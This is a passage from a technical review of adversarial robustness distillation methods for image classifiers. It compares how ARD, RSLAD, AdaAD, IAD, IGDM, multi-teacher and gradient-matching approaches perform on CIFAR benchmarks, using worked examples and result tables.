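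Their aim is a student that agrees with its teacher everywhere within the budget. Nobody can average the disagreement over every permitted image, but if the largest disagreement is small, all the others are too. PGD only approximates this maximum, so it can't guarantee agreement everywhere. They also object to fixed targets, because a student that has to output $T(x)$ for every permitted perturbation must be flat around the image even though the teacher is not. They blame this excess smoothness for lost clean accuracy.

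AdaAD's attack does not need to fool the student, so it can use a larger budget during training. Huang and colleagues raised the training budget from 8/255 to 32/255 but still tested at 8/255. With a WRN-34-20 teacher, a ResNet-18's AutoAttack accuracy on CIFAR-10 rose from 51.37% to 54.23%, and its clean accuracy barely changed. With a weaker WRN-34-10 teacher, its AutoAttack accuracy rose from 50.06% to 52.86%, above the teacher's own 51.79%. At the larger budget, every other method they tried fell below 60% clean accuracy and 40% AutoAttack accuracy. One of these methods, AKD, also queries the teacher on the attacked image, so that alone does not prevent the drop, and AdaAD probably avoids it because of its attack.

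AdaAD's attack requires a lot of computation. Its loss depends on the teacher's output at the current perturbed image, so each of the 10 steps needs a forward and a backward pass through the teacher. Lee, Cho and Kim (2023), in *Indirect Gradient Matching for Adversarial Robust Distillation*, measured training time and memory for a ResNet-18 student of a WRN-28-10 teacher on CIFAR-100. AdaAD took 10.62 minutes per epoch and 4,711 MB of memory, compared with 2.26 minutes and 2,063 MB when its attack was replaced with PGD on the student alone.

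### A worked example

Suppose the image shows a cat, and the attack can choose between two permitted perturbations, A and B. The networks give these invented probabilities:

| Image | Network | Cat | Dog | Truck |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | Teacher | 0.80 | 0.15 | 0.05 |
| Clean | Student | 0.70 | 0.20 | 0.10 |
| A | Teacher | 0.55 | 0.40 | 0.05 |
| A | Student | 0.40 | 0.50 | 0.10 |
| B | Teacher | 0.78 | 0.17 | 0.05 |
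| B | Student | 0.50 | 0.20 | 0.30 |

The student mistakes A for a dog. It gets B right, but gives far too much probability to "truck". With a temperature of 1 and the teacher's probabilities first in the KL divergence, the three attacks rate the images as follows:

| Attack | Loss on A | Loss on B | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| ARD, $-\ln S_{\text{cat}}(x')$ | 0.92 | 0.69 | A |
| RSLAD, $\mathrm{KL}(T(x)\,\Vert\,S(x'))$ | 0.34 | 0.24 | A |
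| AdaAD, $\mathrm{KL}(T(x')\,\Vert\,S(x'))$ | 0.05 | 0.23 | B |

AdaAD chooses image B, which does not fool the student, over image A. The teacher's prediction on A is uncertain too, so the two networks' outputs there are close. Putting the student first in the divergence, as Huang and colleagues do, raises the loss on B to 0.35, but AdaAD still chooses B.

Each method then trains on the image it chose. With α at 1, ARD's loss is

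$$0.80\ln\frac{0.80}{0.40} + 0.15\ln\frac{0.15}{0.50} + 0.05\ln\frac{0.05}{0.10} = 0.339$$

RSLAD adds the divergence on the clean image, which is 0.029. At the ratio of 5 to 1, its loss is $\tfrac{5}{6}(0.339) + \tfrac{1}{6}(0.029) = 0.288$. AdaAD's loss is 0.230, its value on B.

The targets matter as much as the sizes of the losses. The gradient of the KL term with respect to each of the student's logits is the student's probability minus the target probability. On image A, ARD's gradient for "cat" is 0.40 − 0.80 = −0.40. With the teacher's output on A as the target, the gradient would be 0.40 − 0.55 = −0.15. ARD therefore pushes the student to give "cat" a higher probability than the teacher does on the same image. That is too demanding for a small network if A really is a borderline image, but if the teacher is just weak on A, a student that matches its output there learns the same weakness.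 AKD's target falls between the two. At an α of 0.75, its target on A is 0.66 for cat, 0.30 for dog and 0.04 for truck.

### IAD: when to follow the teacher

Zhu, Yao and colleagues (2021), in *Reliable Adversarial Distillation with Unreliable Teachers*, start from the possibility that the teacher is weak on such images. As the student becomes more robust, the attacks against it get harder, and they found that the teacher classifies fewer and fewer of the resulting images correctly. Their method, Introspective Adversarial Distillation (IAD), sorts training images into three cases:

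- If the teacher is right on both the clean and the attacked image, the student should follow the teacher.
- If the teacher is right on the clean image but wrong on the attacked one, the student should also draw on its own clean output.
- If the teacher is wrong on the clean image, the student should rely on its own clean output.

A teacher can be wrong on the clean image and right on the attacked one, because the attack targets the student. The paper rules this case out on the grounds that an attack can only make a prediction worse, which would follow if the attack targeted the teacher.

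In practice, a smooth weight $w = p^{\beta}$ replaces the three cases, where $p$ is the probability the teacher gives the correct class on the attacked image and $\beta = 0.1$. A term that pulls the student's output on the attacked image towards its output on the clean image gets the weight $1-w$.

| Teacher's probability for the correct class | 0.9 | 0.5 | 0.1 | 0.01 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weight on the student's own output | 0.01 | 0.07 | 0.21 | 0.37 |

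Even when the teacher is almost certainly wrong, the student's own output gets little more than a third of the weight given to the teacher's. IAD-I, the version built on ARD, never reduces the teacher's weight. Zhu and colleagues tried reducing it and got slightly lower PGD-20 accuracy on CIFAR-10 (51.77% against 52.14%). IAD-I is therefore ARD plus the consistency term from TRADES, with that term made somewhat stronger on images where the teacher does badly. The extra term starts only after a warm-up of 60 epochs on CIFAR-10 or 80 on CIFAR-100, because an untrained student's outputs are uninformative.

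The test also doesn't match the target in IAD-I, because it checks the teacher on the attacked image while the target is the teacher's output on the clean image. The teacher can be right on the clean image even when it is wrong on the attacked one.

Comparing the test with a fixed weight on the consistency term shows what the test adds. The students are ResNet-18 models on CIFAR-10. The last column uses a Carlini–Wagner (C&W) attack, which optimizes the gap between logits instead of the cross-entropy.

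| Weight on the student's own output | Clean | PGD-20 | C&W |
|---|---|---|---|
| $1-w$ | 82.09% | 52.14% | 50.74% |
| 1 | 80.04% | 54.14% | 50.88% |
| 4 | 77.34% | 55.78% | 51.29% |

A weight of 4 adds 3.6 points under PGD-20 but only 0.6 under C&W, and it lowers clean accuracy by nearly 5 points. Most of the apparent robustness is specific to the PGD test. The weight $1-w$ mainly preserves clean accuracy by keeping the term small.

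Huang and colleagues combined IAD and AdaAD into AdaIAD. With the WRN-34-20 teacher, it raised a ResNet-18's accuracy under AutoAttack from 51.37% to 52.96%, but with the WRN-34-10 it lowered a MobileNetV2's from 47.97% to 46.03%. When Lee and colleagues repeated the ResNet-18 comparison with the same type of teacher, AdaAD scored 52.47% and AdaIAD 52.30%. The benefit of IAD's weighting is therefore doubtful, although IAD-I takes only about 17% more time per epoch and 22% more memory than ARD.

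### IGDM: matching how the outputs change

The other methods compare outputs at one or two points. A student can match its teacher on the clean image even if its output changes far more under a perturbation. Suppose both networks give "cat" a logit of 5 on the clean image. The teacher's logit falls to 4 on $x+\delta$ and rises to 6 on $x-\delta$, while the student's falls to 2 and rises to 8. From $x-\delta$ to $x+\delta$, the teacher's logit changes by −2 and the student's by −6.

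Lee and colleagues' Indirect Gradient Distillation Module (IGDM) penalises the gap between those two differences to match the networks' input gradients, meaning how fast each output changes as each pixel value changes. IGDM adds an extra term to an existing method and uses that method's attack.

The link between differences and gradients comes from a Taylor expansion. Write $J_f$ for the matrix of derivatives of the outputs of network $f$ with respect to the pixels of $x$. If the network is close to linear within the budget, then

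$$f(x+\delta) \approx f(x) + J_f\delta, \qquad f(x-\delta) \approx f(x) - J_f\delta$$

Subtracting the second from the first removes $f(x)$ and leaves

$$f(x+\delta) - f(x-\delta) \approx 2J_f\delta$$

The IGDM term is therefore approximately $D(2J_S\delta,\ 2J_T\delta)$, which is zero when the student's and teacher's gradients have the same effect along $\delta$. Second-order curvature changes both outputs by the same amount and cancels in the subtraction, so only higher-order terms cause errors.

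One perturbation tests the gradients in only one direction, so the term does not force them to be equal. But the attack finds new perturbations throughout training, and these gradually cover more directions. It also tends to find directions in which the output changes a lot, which gives the loss a strong signal. The distance $D$ is a KL divergence, though L1 and L2 distances gave almost the same results. The weight λ rises linearly during training, which the paper's main formula does not show.

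To check linearity, Lee and colleagues added random noise of up to 8/255 to CIFAR-100 images. For three robust teachers, the linear approximation's error was only 1.2% to 1.6% of the size of the output. The error also stayed small throughout adversarial training and ARD, but kept growing in ordinary training. This is weaker evidence of linearity than it looks, because IGDM uses adversarial perturbations, which move the output much more than random noise does. The error is also measured relative to the whole output, so it could be a large part of a small change in the output.

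Comparisons with other extra terms are more convincing. The students in the table below are ResNet-18s trained on CIFAR-100 with a WRN-28-10 teacher. For each of the two alternatives, it shows the weight that gave the best AutoAttack score. The last column is the average cosine similarity between the student's and the teacher's input gradients, where 1 means they point the same way.

| Term added to ARD | Clean | AutoAttack | Gradient similarity |
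|---|---|---|---|
| None | 61.51% | 24.77% | 0.439 |
| Match the gradients directly | 61.05% | 25.33% | 0.453 |
| Push the student's difference to zero | 52.21% | 25.98% | 0.464 |
| IGDM | 61.62% | 28.79% | 0.571 |

Matching the gradients directly hardly helps. A small weight does not align them, and a very large one severely harms training, with clean accuracy falling to 43.22% at a weight of 10,000. Pushing the student's difference to zero tests whether IGDM helps only by making the student flatter. Doing so lowers clean accuracy by 9 points and improves robustness much less than IGDM does, so the teacher's difference must carry useful information.

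IGDM needs extra forward passes, but no teacher gradients during the attack unless the base method already uses them. Adding it to AdaAD raised the time per epoch from 10.62 to 11.21 minutes. With a PGD attack on the student alone, AdaAD plus IGDM took only 3.36 minutes and still scored 29.34% under AutoAttack, compared with 28.06% for the full AdaAD.

### The gains first reported

The table gives results from each method's own paper. Every student is a ResNet-18. The baseline is ARD for RSLAD and IAD, adversarial training for AKD, the best earlier distillation method for AdaAD, and AdaAD for IGDM.

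| Method | Dataset | Teacher | Baseline, AutoAttack | Method, AutoAttack | Gain, points | Change in clean accuracy, points |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| RSLAD | CIFAR-10 | WRN-34-10 | 49.19% | 51.49% | +2.30 | −0.55 |
| RSLAD | CIFAR-100 | WRN-70-16 | 25.65% | 26.70% | +1.05 | −2.90 |
| IAD-I | CIFAR-10 | ResNet-18, TRADES | 49.92% | 50.17% | +0.25 | −0.87 |
| IAD-I | CIFAR-100 | ResNet-18, TRADES | 25.36% | 25.84% | +0.48 | −0.63 |
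| AKD | CIFAR-10 | ResNet-18, adversarial training | 46.99% | 47.66% | +0.67 | −1.52 |
| AKD | CIFAR-100 | ResNet-18, adversarial training | 19.67% | 24.61% | +4.94 | −0.04 |
| AdaAD | CIFAR-10 | WRN-34-20 | 49.85% | 51.37% | +1.52 | +0.87 |
| AdaAD | CIFAR-100 | WRN-34-10 | 27.77% | 26.74% | −1.03 | +2.64 |
| AdaAD + IGDM | CIFAR-10 | WRN-34-10 | 52.79% | 54.02% | +1.23 | +0.09 |
| AdaAD + IGDM | CIFAR-100 | WRN-28-10 | 28.06% | 30.32% | +2.26 | +0.01 |

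Some of these gains are less reliable than they look. RSLAD was trained for longer than ARD, and its lead on CIFAR-10 falls to 1.8 points when ARD is also trained for 300 epochs. IAD-I's 0.25-point gain could easily be due to chance. Maroto and colleagues averaged four runs and found a standard deviation of 0.17 points for their best CIFAR-10 student, but Zhu and colleagues don't report a standard deviation. With an adversarially trained teacher, IAD-I's gain on CIFAR-10 was a little larger, at 0.61 points.

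AKD's gain on CIFAR-100 starts from a weak baseline of 19.67%. Zi and colleagues got about 2 points more, 21.79%, from an adversarially trained ResNet-18 at its best checkpoint. AKD also has little advantage over RSLAD. With the same CIFAR-10 teacher, Maroto and colleagues measured 47.66% for AKD and 47.31% for RSLAD. Their result for a large network is more impressive. Distilling a WideResNet-28 from another WideResNet-28 raised robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 from 58.18% to 61.23% and also improved clean accuracy.

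AdaAD scores below RSLAD on CIFAR-100 with this student, but with a MobileNetV2 it beats every earlier method on that dataset (25.91% against 24.65% for AKD, the next best). Its lead on CIFAR-10 is partly due to a weak RSLAD baseline. Huang and colleagues trained RSLAD without its clean term and for fewer epochs than in the original RSLAD paper, and it reached only 48.66%. When Lee and colleagues reran both methods with a similar teacher, RSLAD scored 52.13% and AdaAD 52.79%, reducing AdaAD's lead from 2.7 points to 0.7.

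Lee and colleagues tuned IGDM's weight separately for each setting but kept the published settings for the base methods, which favours IGDM. But tuning cannot explain the whole gain, because adding IGDM to ARD on CIFAR-100 gave between 27.85% and 28.79% at every weight from 20 to 300, at least 3 points above ARD alone.

### The conflict with ARD's appendix

Goldblum and colleagues rejected both a KL-based attack and the teacher's output on the attacked image because each lowered clean accuracy without improving robustness. Yet RSLAD uses a KL-based attack, AKD uses the teacher's output on the attacked image, and AdaAD uses both.

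The appendix gives no numbers for either finding and does not name the networks or the temperature. If Goldblum and colleagues used their main CIFAR-10 settings, the experiments compare as follows:

| | ARD | RSLAD | AdaAD |
|---|---|---|---|
| Teacher | WRN-34-10, TRADES | WRN-34-10, TRADES | WRN-34-10 and WRN-34-20 from other groups |
| Temperature | 30 | 1 | Not stated |
| Student | MobileNetV2 | ResNet-18 and MobileNetV2 | ResNet-18 and MobileNetV2 |
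| Main baseline | Adversarial training, TRADES | ARD | ARD, IAD, RSLAD, AKD |
| Strongest test | PGD with 1,000 steps | AutoAttack | AutoAttack |

The teachers of ARD and RSLAD have identical clean and PGD-20 scores, so they may be the same network.

The disagreement over the KL-based attack is small. When Zi and colleagues changed only ARD's attack, robust accuracy rose by 0.65 points under AutoAttack and 0.35 under PGD-20. Goldblum and colleagues did not have AutoAttack, and could reasonably have read a 0.35-point change as no improvement. Most of RSLAD's gain appears only when both the attack and the loss change, a combination Goldblum and colleagues do not report.

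Temperature might explain why they lost clean accuracy. At a temperature of 30, the KL divergence is close to a squared distance between logits, so an attack can increase it through any large change in the logits, whether or not that change makes misclassification more likely. At a temperature of 1, the attack concentrates on changes that shift probability between classes. Nobody has tested this explanation. Zhu and colleagues varied ARD's temperature and found that PGD-20 accuracy fell only from 51.36% at 1 to 50.15% at 100, but they used the cross-entropy attack throughout.

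The disagreement over the target is harder to resolve, because Zi and colleagues side with Goldblum and colleagues. They changed the target and then the attack in RSLAD, again with a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10:

| Training attack | Target on the attacked image | Clean | AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|---|
| $\mathrm{KL}(S(x'), T(x))$ | $T(x)$ | 83.38% | 51.49% |
| $\mathrm{KL}(S(x'), T(x))$ | $T(x')$ | 82.95% | 51.26% |
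| $\mathrm{KL}(S(x'), T(x'))$ | $T(x')$ | 79.04% | 49.83% |

The new target alone makes almost no difference, but the new attack lowers clean accuracy by nearly 4 points and accuracy under AutoAttack by 1.4 points. Except for a term on the clean image, the method in the last row is AdaAD, which is supposed to improve clean accuracy.

Lee and colleagues' results on CIFAR-100 suggest the opposite. They trained ResNet-18 students using three published robust WideResNets as teachers (BDM-AT, LTD and IKL-AT). The figures are AutoAttack accuracies.

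| Training attack | Target on the attacked image | BDM-AT | LTD | IKL-AT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cross-entropy | $T(x)$ (ARD) | 24.77% | 25.74% | 23.18% |
| Cross-entropy | $T(x')$ | 25.62% | 26.57% | 23.37% |
| $\mathrm{KL}(S(x'), T(x))$ | $T(x)$ (RSLAD) | 26.76% | 26.94% | 25.27% |
| $\mathrm{KL}(S(x'), T(x'))$ | $T(x')$ (AdaAD) | 28.06% | 27.81% | 26.89% |

The second and fourth rows of the table differ only in the attack, and AdaAD's attack adds between 1.2 and 3.5 points. The small differences between the two targets may have other causes, because ARD's published settings for CIFAR-100 include a label term and a higher temperature, and RSLAD trained for longer.

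A difference in how the attack handles the teacher may explain the reversal. AdaAD's attack follows the gradient through both the teacher and the student. Zi and colleagues do not say whether theirs did. If they held the teacher's output constant when computing each step, their attack did not account for how that output would change, and so they were not testing AdaAD's attack.

How the teacher was trained may also matter. Zhu and colleagues compared ARD with a method they call AKD² (unrelated to AKD), which uses the robust teacher's output on the attacked image along with labels and a second, ordinary teacher. On CIFAR-10 with ResNet-18s, the two methods tied when the robust teacher was trained with adversarial training, at 48.05% for ARD and 48.08% for AKD². When the teacher was trained with TRADES, ARD led, 49.92% to 48.52%. The pattern was the same on CIFAR-100. This fits Zi and colleagues'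 result, since their teacher was also trained with TRADES. But when Zhu and colleagues used WRN-34-10s as teacher and student, the two methods tied even when the teacher was trained with TRADES.

The choice of dataset cannot fully explain why AdaAD's attack helps in one set of experiments and hurts in another, because AdaAD also does well on CIFAR-10 in the experiments of Huang and colleagues and Lee and colleagues. Weak baselines inflate AdaAD's lead, but they cannot explain the reversal either. It remains unexplained, and settling it would take AdaAD runs with the TRADES WideResNet, with and without the gradient through the teacher and with everything else fixed. For anyone using that teacher now, the closest available comparison favours RSLAD, which also avoids AdaAD's compute-intensive attack.

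## Adding teachers, training examples or further matching terms

ARD and RSLAD use one teacher, train on one attacked version of each image, and match only the teacher's final output. Each later method adds teachers, training examples or matching terms. Every addition requires more compute or preparation, and several of these methods lack AutoAttack results.

### A second teacher for clean accuracy

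Robust students classify clean images much less accurately than ordinary networks do. Zhao, Wang and Wei (2023), in *Mitigating Accuracy-Robustness Trade-off via Balanced Multi-Teacher Adversarial Distillation*, measured 94.57% clean accuracy on CIFAR-10 for an ordinary ResNet-18 and 83.99% for one trained with RSLAD. A robust teacher can do little to close this gap, since theirs had a clean accuracy of only 84.91%. They therefore added an ordinary ResNet-56 as a second teacher, which has 93.18% clean accuracy and no robustness.

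Their earlier method, MTARD (Multi-Teacher Adversarial Robustness Distillation), uses ARD's attack and minimises

$$w_{\text{nat}}\,\mathrm{KL}\big(S(x), T_{\text{nat}}(x)\big) + w_{\text{adv}}\,\mathrm{KL}\big(S(x'), T_{\text{adv}}(x')\big)$$

The ordinary teacher $T_{\text{nat}}$ supplies targets only for clean images, and the robust teacher $T_{\text{adv}}$ only for attacked ones.

With fixed weights, the student may learn the easier task and neglect the other. MTARD divides each loss by its value at the start of training, giving $\tilde L_{\text{nat}}$ and $\tilde L_{\text{adv}}$, and shifts weight towards the loss that has fallen less:

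$$w_{\text{adv}} \leftarrow 0.025\,\frac{\tilde L_{\text{adv}}}{\tilde L_{\text{nat}}+\tilde L_{\text{adv}}} + 0.975\,w_{\text{adv}}$$

The clean weight follows the same rule. Suppose the clean loss has fallen to 20% of its starting value and the adversarial loss to 60%. The fraction is then 0.75, so an adversarial weight of 0.5 rises to 0.506 after one batch and keeps moving towards 0.75 while the imbalance lasts.

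B-MTARD, the balanced version, also evens out how confident the two teachers are. It measures confidence as $\log C - H$, where $C$ is the number of classes and $H$ is the entropy of the teacher's probabilities. On CIFAR-10 this runs from 0 for a uniform guess to 2.30 for complete certainty. The ordinary teacher scored 2.25 and the robust one 1.34. After each batch, B-MTARD raises the more confident teacher's temperature by 0.001 and lowers the other's by the same amount, keeping both between 1 and 10. Both temperatures usually start at 1, the lower limit, so in practice it is mostly the ordinary teacher's that changes. By the end of training the scores were 1.25 and 1.32.

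These are results for ResNet-18 students on CIFAR-10:

| Method | Clean | PGD-20 | AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|---|
| TRADES, no teacher | 83.00% | 52.35% | 49.03% |
| RSLAD | 83.99% | 53.94% | 50.98% |
| MTARD | 87.36% | 50.73% | 46.18% |
| B-MTARD | 88.20% | 51.68% | 47.44% |

B-MTARD has 4.2 points more clean accuracy than RSLAD but 3.5 points less robust accuracy under AutoAttack, where it falls below even TRADES. Zhao and colleagues compare methods and choose checkpoints by the average of clean and robust accuracy. On that measure, B-MTARD leads RSLAD by 0.3 points under AutoAttack, so it mostly trades robust accuracy for clean accuracy.

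B-MTARD trades robustness for clean accuracy at a fairly good rate, though. With a MobileNetV2, it gains 5.9 points of clean accuracy over RSLAD and loses 5.7 points under PGD-20. When Goldblum and colleagues lowered ARD's α from 1 to 0.90, they gained 4 points of clean accuracy and lost 9 points of robust accuracy.

Most of the benefit of balancing comes from adjusting the temperatures, which raises the average of clean accuracy and robust accuracy under PGD-20 by 1.4 points over fixed settings. Adjusting the loss weights as well adds 0.3 points.

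*CIARD* (2025) makes three changes to the two-teacher scheme. The first addresses the problem behind IAD, that the robust teacher gets worse at classifying the attacked images as the student improves. From epoch 50 of 300, CIARD trains the robust teacher on those images and their labels, at a very low learning rate of 1e-5. The second change is a "push loss". On attacked images that the ordinary teacher misclassifies, CIARD subtracts the KL divergence between the student and that teacher from the loss, which drives the student away from the wrong answer. The third is an attack that searches for images where the student and the ordinary teacher disagree most. Each attack step therefore requires a gradient through the ordinary teacher, and each batch from epoch 50 requires a weight update for the large robust teacher.

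CIARD's gains are small. In its ablation, retraining the teacher added 0.9 points of clean accuracy and 0.2 points under a 20-step PGD attack (PGD-20), while the push loss added 0.2 and 0.5 points. The full method reached 88.87% clean accuracy and 51.70% under PGD-20, compared with 88.20% and 51.68% for B-MTARD. This lead may come from the training recipe. Most of the scores *CIARD* gives for older methods match those of Zhao and colleagues to the last digit, which suggests that they were not rerun, while CIARD itself used a smaller batch and a different learning-rate schedule. *CIARD* reports no AutoAttack result. The method scored 80.03% against Square Attack, but with 100 queries instead of the 5,000 that AutoAttack allows.

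### A peer that learns alongside the student

PeerAiD (Jung, Jang and colleagues, 2024) goes further than retraining the teacher. According to *ProARD* (Mousavi, Mousavi and Daneshtalab, 2025), it trains a peer network alongside the student, so that the peer specialises in defending the student. An ordinary robust teacher has learned to resist attacks on itself, which can differ from attacks on a smaller network. A peer can also adapt as the student's weaknesses change. However, this means updating a second network on every batch, and its outputs can't be computed in advance.

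A recent rerun of PeerAiD shows little benefit. In *Collaboratively Guided Adversarial Robust Distillation with Teacher-Favorable Examples* (2026), Li, Liu and colleagues trained ResNet-18 students with several methods. On CIFAR-10, PeerAiD scored 50.25% under AutoAttack, about the same as ARD (50.01%) and below RSLAD (51.49%). On CIFAR-100, it scored 27.97%, about the same as RSLAD (28.00%) and 1.6 points above ARD. PeerAiD was a baseline for their own method, so they may not have tuned it as carefully as its inventors would.

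### Matching input gradients

KDIGA (knowledge distillation with input gradient alignment), from Shao and colleagues, has the same aim as IGDM, to make the student's output change as the teacher's does, but it needs no training attack. It adds a term to clean-image distillation:

$$\lambda\,\big\|\nabla_x \mathrm{CE}(S(x), y) - \nabla_x \mathrm{CE}(T(x), y)\big\|_2$$

The term is small when a change to any pixel affects both networks' losses in nearly the same way. Computing it for each batch takes an input gradient from each network and another backward pass through the student's gradient, but this is still much less work than 10 attack steps.

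Shao and colleagues offer a proof that a KDIGA student is at least as robust as its teacher if two assumptions hold. The student must be "perfect", with a loss of exactly zero on every image, and both networks must be linear throughout the region in which the teacher's answer is stable. Zero loss is supposed to make the student's outputs and gradients equal to the teacher's. The value and gradient of a linear function at one point determine it everywhere, so the two networks would agree on every perturbed image in that region, and the student's answer would be stable there too.

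The proof has a gap. Write $p_i$ for the probability of class $i$, $z_i$ for its logit, and $y_i$ for the label, which is 1 for the correct class and 0 otherwise. The gradient in the loss is

$$\nabla_x \mathrm{CE} = \sum_i (p_i - y_i)\,\nabla_x z_i$$

Two networks can have the same weighted sum of logit gradients while the individual gradients differ, so matching the sum does not make the networks equal. The proof also assumes zero loss, but KDIGA's loss includes the cross-entropy with the label, which is zero only if the correct class has probability 1. In that case every weight $p_i - y_i$ is zero, and the gradient term constrains nothing. The proof requires nonzero weights, which contradicts the assumption of zero loss. Dropping the label term and matching the gradient of every logit would repair the argument, but only for images on which the match is exact.

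Real students are also far from linear. Shao and colleagues measured how much the cross-entropy differs from its linear approximation within 8/255. The largest gap was 4.9 for the KDIGA student, whose loss on clean images was only 0.24, and 3.0 for an ARD student. ARD's input gradients were as close to the teacher's as KDIGA's were, even though ARD has no gradient term.

All of these CIFAR-10 results are for a MobileNetV2 with a TRADES WideResNet as teacher, and none has an AutoAttack score:

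| Method | Training attack | Clean | PGD-20 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clean-image distillation | No | 92.56% | 5.97% |
| KDIGA | No | 93.03% | 17.81% |
| ARD | Yes | 91.65% | 20.73% |
| ARD with KDIGA on attacked images | Yes | 90.67% | 27.50% |

KDIGA looks nearly as good as ARD here only because all four methods give the label half the weight. Goldblum and colleagues' ARD student, trained without a label term, scored 50.42%.

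The stronger evidence for KDIGA comes from ImageNet, where ARD did not converge in the same experiments. Under AutoAttack with a budget of 0.003, a ResNet-18 student kept 31.9% accuracy and its adversarially trained ResNet-50 teacher kept 42.5%. At 0.01, less than a third of 8/255, accuracy fell to 3.9% for the student and 30.0% for the teacher. The student's sharper drop would be expected, because matching gradients at a single point gives little information about the network's behaviour further from that point.

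### Matching inner layers

*MixACM* (Awais, Zhou and colleagues, 2021) matches the networks' inner layers instead. Each layer of a convolutional network produces a set of channels, and each channel responds to some pattern in the image. After each block of layers, MixACM records every channel's highest value, scales the list to length 1, and penalises the squared distance between the student's list and the teacher's. If a teacher's two channels peak at 3 and 4, the scaled list is (0.6, 0.8). A student with peaks of 6 and 8 has a loss of 0, while one with peaks of 4 and 3 has a loss of 0.08. When the networks have different numbers of channels, a pooling step resizes one of the lists.

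Each training image is a mixup blend, a weighted average of two images, with their labels averaged in the same proportions. The full loss also includes terms for the blended labels and the teacher's soft labels. Training requires access to the teacher's inner layers, but no attack or input gradients.

This works surprisingly well for large students. A WRN-34-10 on CIFAR-10 averaged 90.76% clean accuracy and 53.93% under AutoAttack over five runs, compared with 84.92% and 53.08% for TRADES. Soft labels alone gave 0% under AutoAttack, and MixACM without mixup gave 47.38%. But the method breaks down as the student shrinks. The teacher in this table is a WRN-28-10:

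| Student | Size relative to teacher | Adversarial training, PGD-20 | MixACM, PGD-20 |
|---|---|---|---|
| WRN-16-10 | 47% | 47.55% | 48.09% |
| WRN-28-5 | 25% | 47.74% | 48.75% |
| WRN-16-5 | 12% | 48.11% | 36.95% |
| WRN-10-1 | 0.2% | 38.85% | 1.15% |

Only the WRN-16-10 has an AutoAttack result, and MixACM scores slightly lower there, at 43.64% against 44.51%. A MobileNetV2 has about 5% of the parameters of a WRN-34-10, so it may well be too small. Awais and colleagues support their use of mixup with a theorem that bounds the adversarial loss, but it covers only two-class problems and assumes that teacher and student have the same structure.

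KDIGA and MixACM save time and keep clean accuracy high because they leave out the training attack. But without it, the student never trains on its own current mistakes and has to generalise from the training images, or blends of them, to perturbed images. The WRN-10-1 could not do this at all, although adversarial training gave the same network 38.85%. For a small student, it is safer to add a matching term to an attack-based method, as IGDM does.

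### Intermediate and targeted examples

PGD produces a series of intermediate images before the final one, and most methods discard them. *Robust Distillation via Untargeted and Targeted Intermediate Adversarial Samples*, by Dong, Koniusz and colleagues, introduces DARWIN, which trains on them too. These images lie at different distances from the decision boundary, so the student learns more about the boundary's shape. DARWIN gives more weight to later steps and to images on which the teacher's and student's predictions differ more.

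A second attack pushes images towards a chosen wrong class. Ordinary PGD tends to move images towards the nearest decision boundary, so the targeted attack is used to reach others. A further term pushes apart the student's predictions for pairs of images, one from each attack, whose original classes differ. The intermediate images need no extra computation because PGD already produces them, but the targeted attack takes another 10 steps.

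With a TRADES WRN-34-10 as teacher, DARWIN's ResNet-18 student reached 84.48% clean accuracy and 52.24% under AutoAttack on CIFAR-10. Zi and colleagues' RSLAD student, trained with the same type of teacher, scored 83.38% and 51.49%. DARWIN's lead under AutoAttack is therefore less than a point, and the training recipes differ. That lead also depends on the weighting, since DARWIN scored only 50.92% when all the intermediate images counted equally. When Dong and colleagues used only steps 1 to 5 of the series, the student scored 50.85%, compared with 51.73% for steps 6 to 10, but the early steps kept clean accuracy 1.5 points higher.

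### An example that favours the teacher

CGARD (Collaboratively Guided Adversarial Robust Distillation), the method Li and colleagues proposed, is the newest of these additions. AdaAD looks for one perturbed image on which the student and teacher disagree. CGARD looks for two, both within the budget of the same clean image. One, $x'_S$, goes to the student. The other, $x''_T$, goes to the teacher, and the teacher must be at least as confident in the correct class there as on the clean image. The search solves

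$$\max_{x'_S,\,x''_T}\ \tfrac12\Big[\mathrm{KL}\big(S(x'_S)\,\|\,T(x''_T)\big) + \mathrm{KL}\big(T(x''_T)\,\|\,S(x'_S)\big)\Big] \quad \text{subject to}\quad \mathrm{CE}(T(x''_T), y) \le \mathrm{CE}(T(x), y)$$

Each of the 10 steps moves both images in the direction that increases the disagreement. If the teacher's image breaks the constraint, CGARD resets it to the clean image. The student then learns from the teacher's outputs on both images:

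$$0.3\,\mathrm{KL}\big(T(x''_T)\,\|\,S(x'_S)\big) + 0.7\,\mathrm{KL}\big(T(x'_S)\,\|\,S(x'_S)\big)$$

The paper motivates the constraint with a bound on the teacher's robustness. Let $\gamma$ be the gap between the logit of the correct class and the next highest, and let $L$ limit how much any logit can change per unit of perturbation. Changing the teacher's answer then takes a perturbation of at least

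$$\frac{\gamma}{2L} \ge \frac{-\log\big(e^{\mathrm{CE}}-1\big)}{2L}$$

A lower cross-entropy raises this minimum, so the teacher's answer is more secure. But the bound is positive only when the teacher gives the correct class a probability above one half, and it does not show that a student learns more from such an image.

In the cat example, the teacher gave "cat" a probability of 0.55 on image A. Suppose CGARD finds a second image on which the teacher gives it 0.90. The two KL terms pull the student towards the weighted average, 0.3 × 0.90 + 0.7 × 0.55 = 0.655, which is almost the same as the 0.66 that AKD got by mixing in the label. Like the label, the second image raises the target for "cat", but it also carries the teacher's probabilities for the wrong classes.

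Li and colleagues trained every method with the same WRN-34-10 teacher. The figures are AutoAttack accuracies:

| Method | CIFAR-10, ResNet-18 | CIFAR-10, MobileNetV2 | CIFAR-100, ResNet-18 | CIFAR-100, MobileNetV2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ARD | 50.01% | 48.67% | 26.42% | 26.02% |
| RSLAD | 51.49% | 50.28% | 28.00% | 26.94% |
| AdaAD | 52.02% | 49.95% | 27.80% | 25.55% |
| CGARD | 52.46% | 50.86% | 28.49% | 27.66% |

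CGARD leads the next best method by 0.4 to 0.7 points in all four settings. The paper reports no repeated seeds, but a lead of that size is more convincing in four settings than in one. For the ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10, CGARD's clean accuracy is 1.3 points lower than AdaAD's. Like AdaAD, it needs a gradient through the teacher at every attack step, and it also has to check the constraint.

The method's accuracy depends on both the joint search and the use of two KL terms. Finding the teacher's image first and then attacking the student, instead of searching jointly, lowered AutoAttack accuracy to 51.01%. With the joint search but only one of the KL terms, the student scored about 51.8%, slightly below AdaAD.

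### Many student sizes, or no training data

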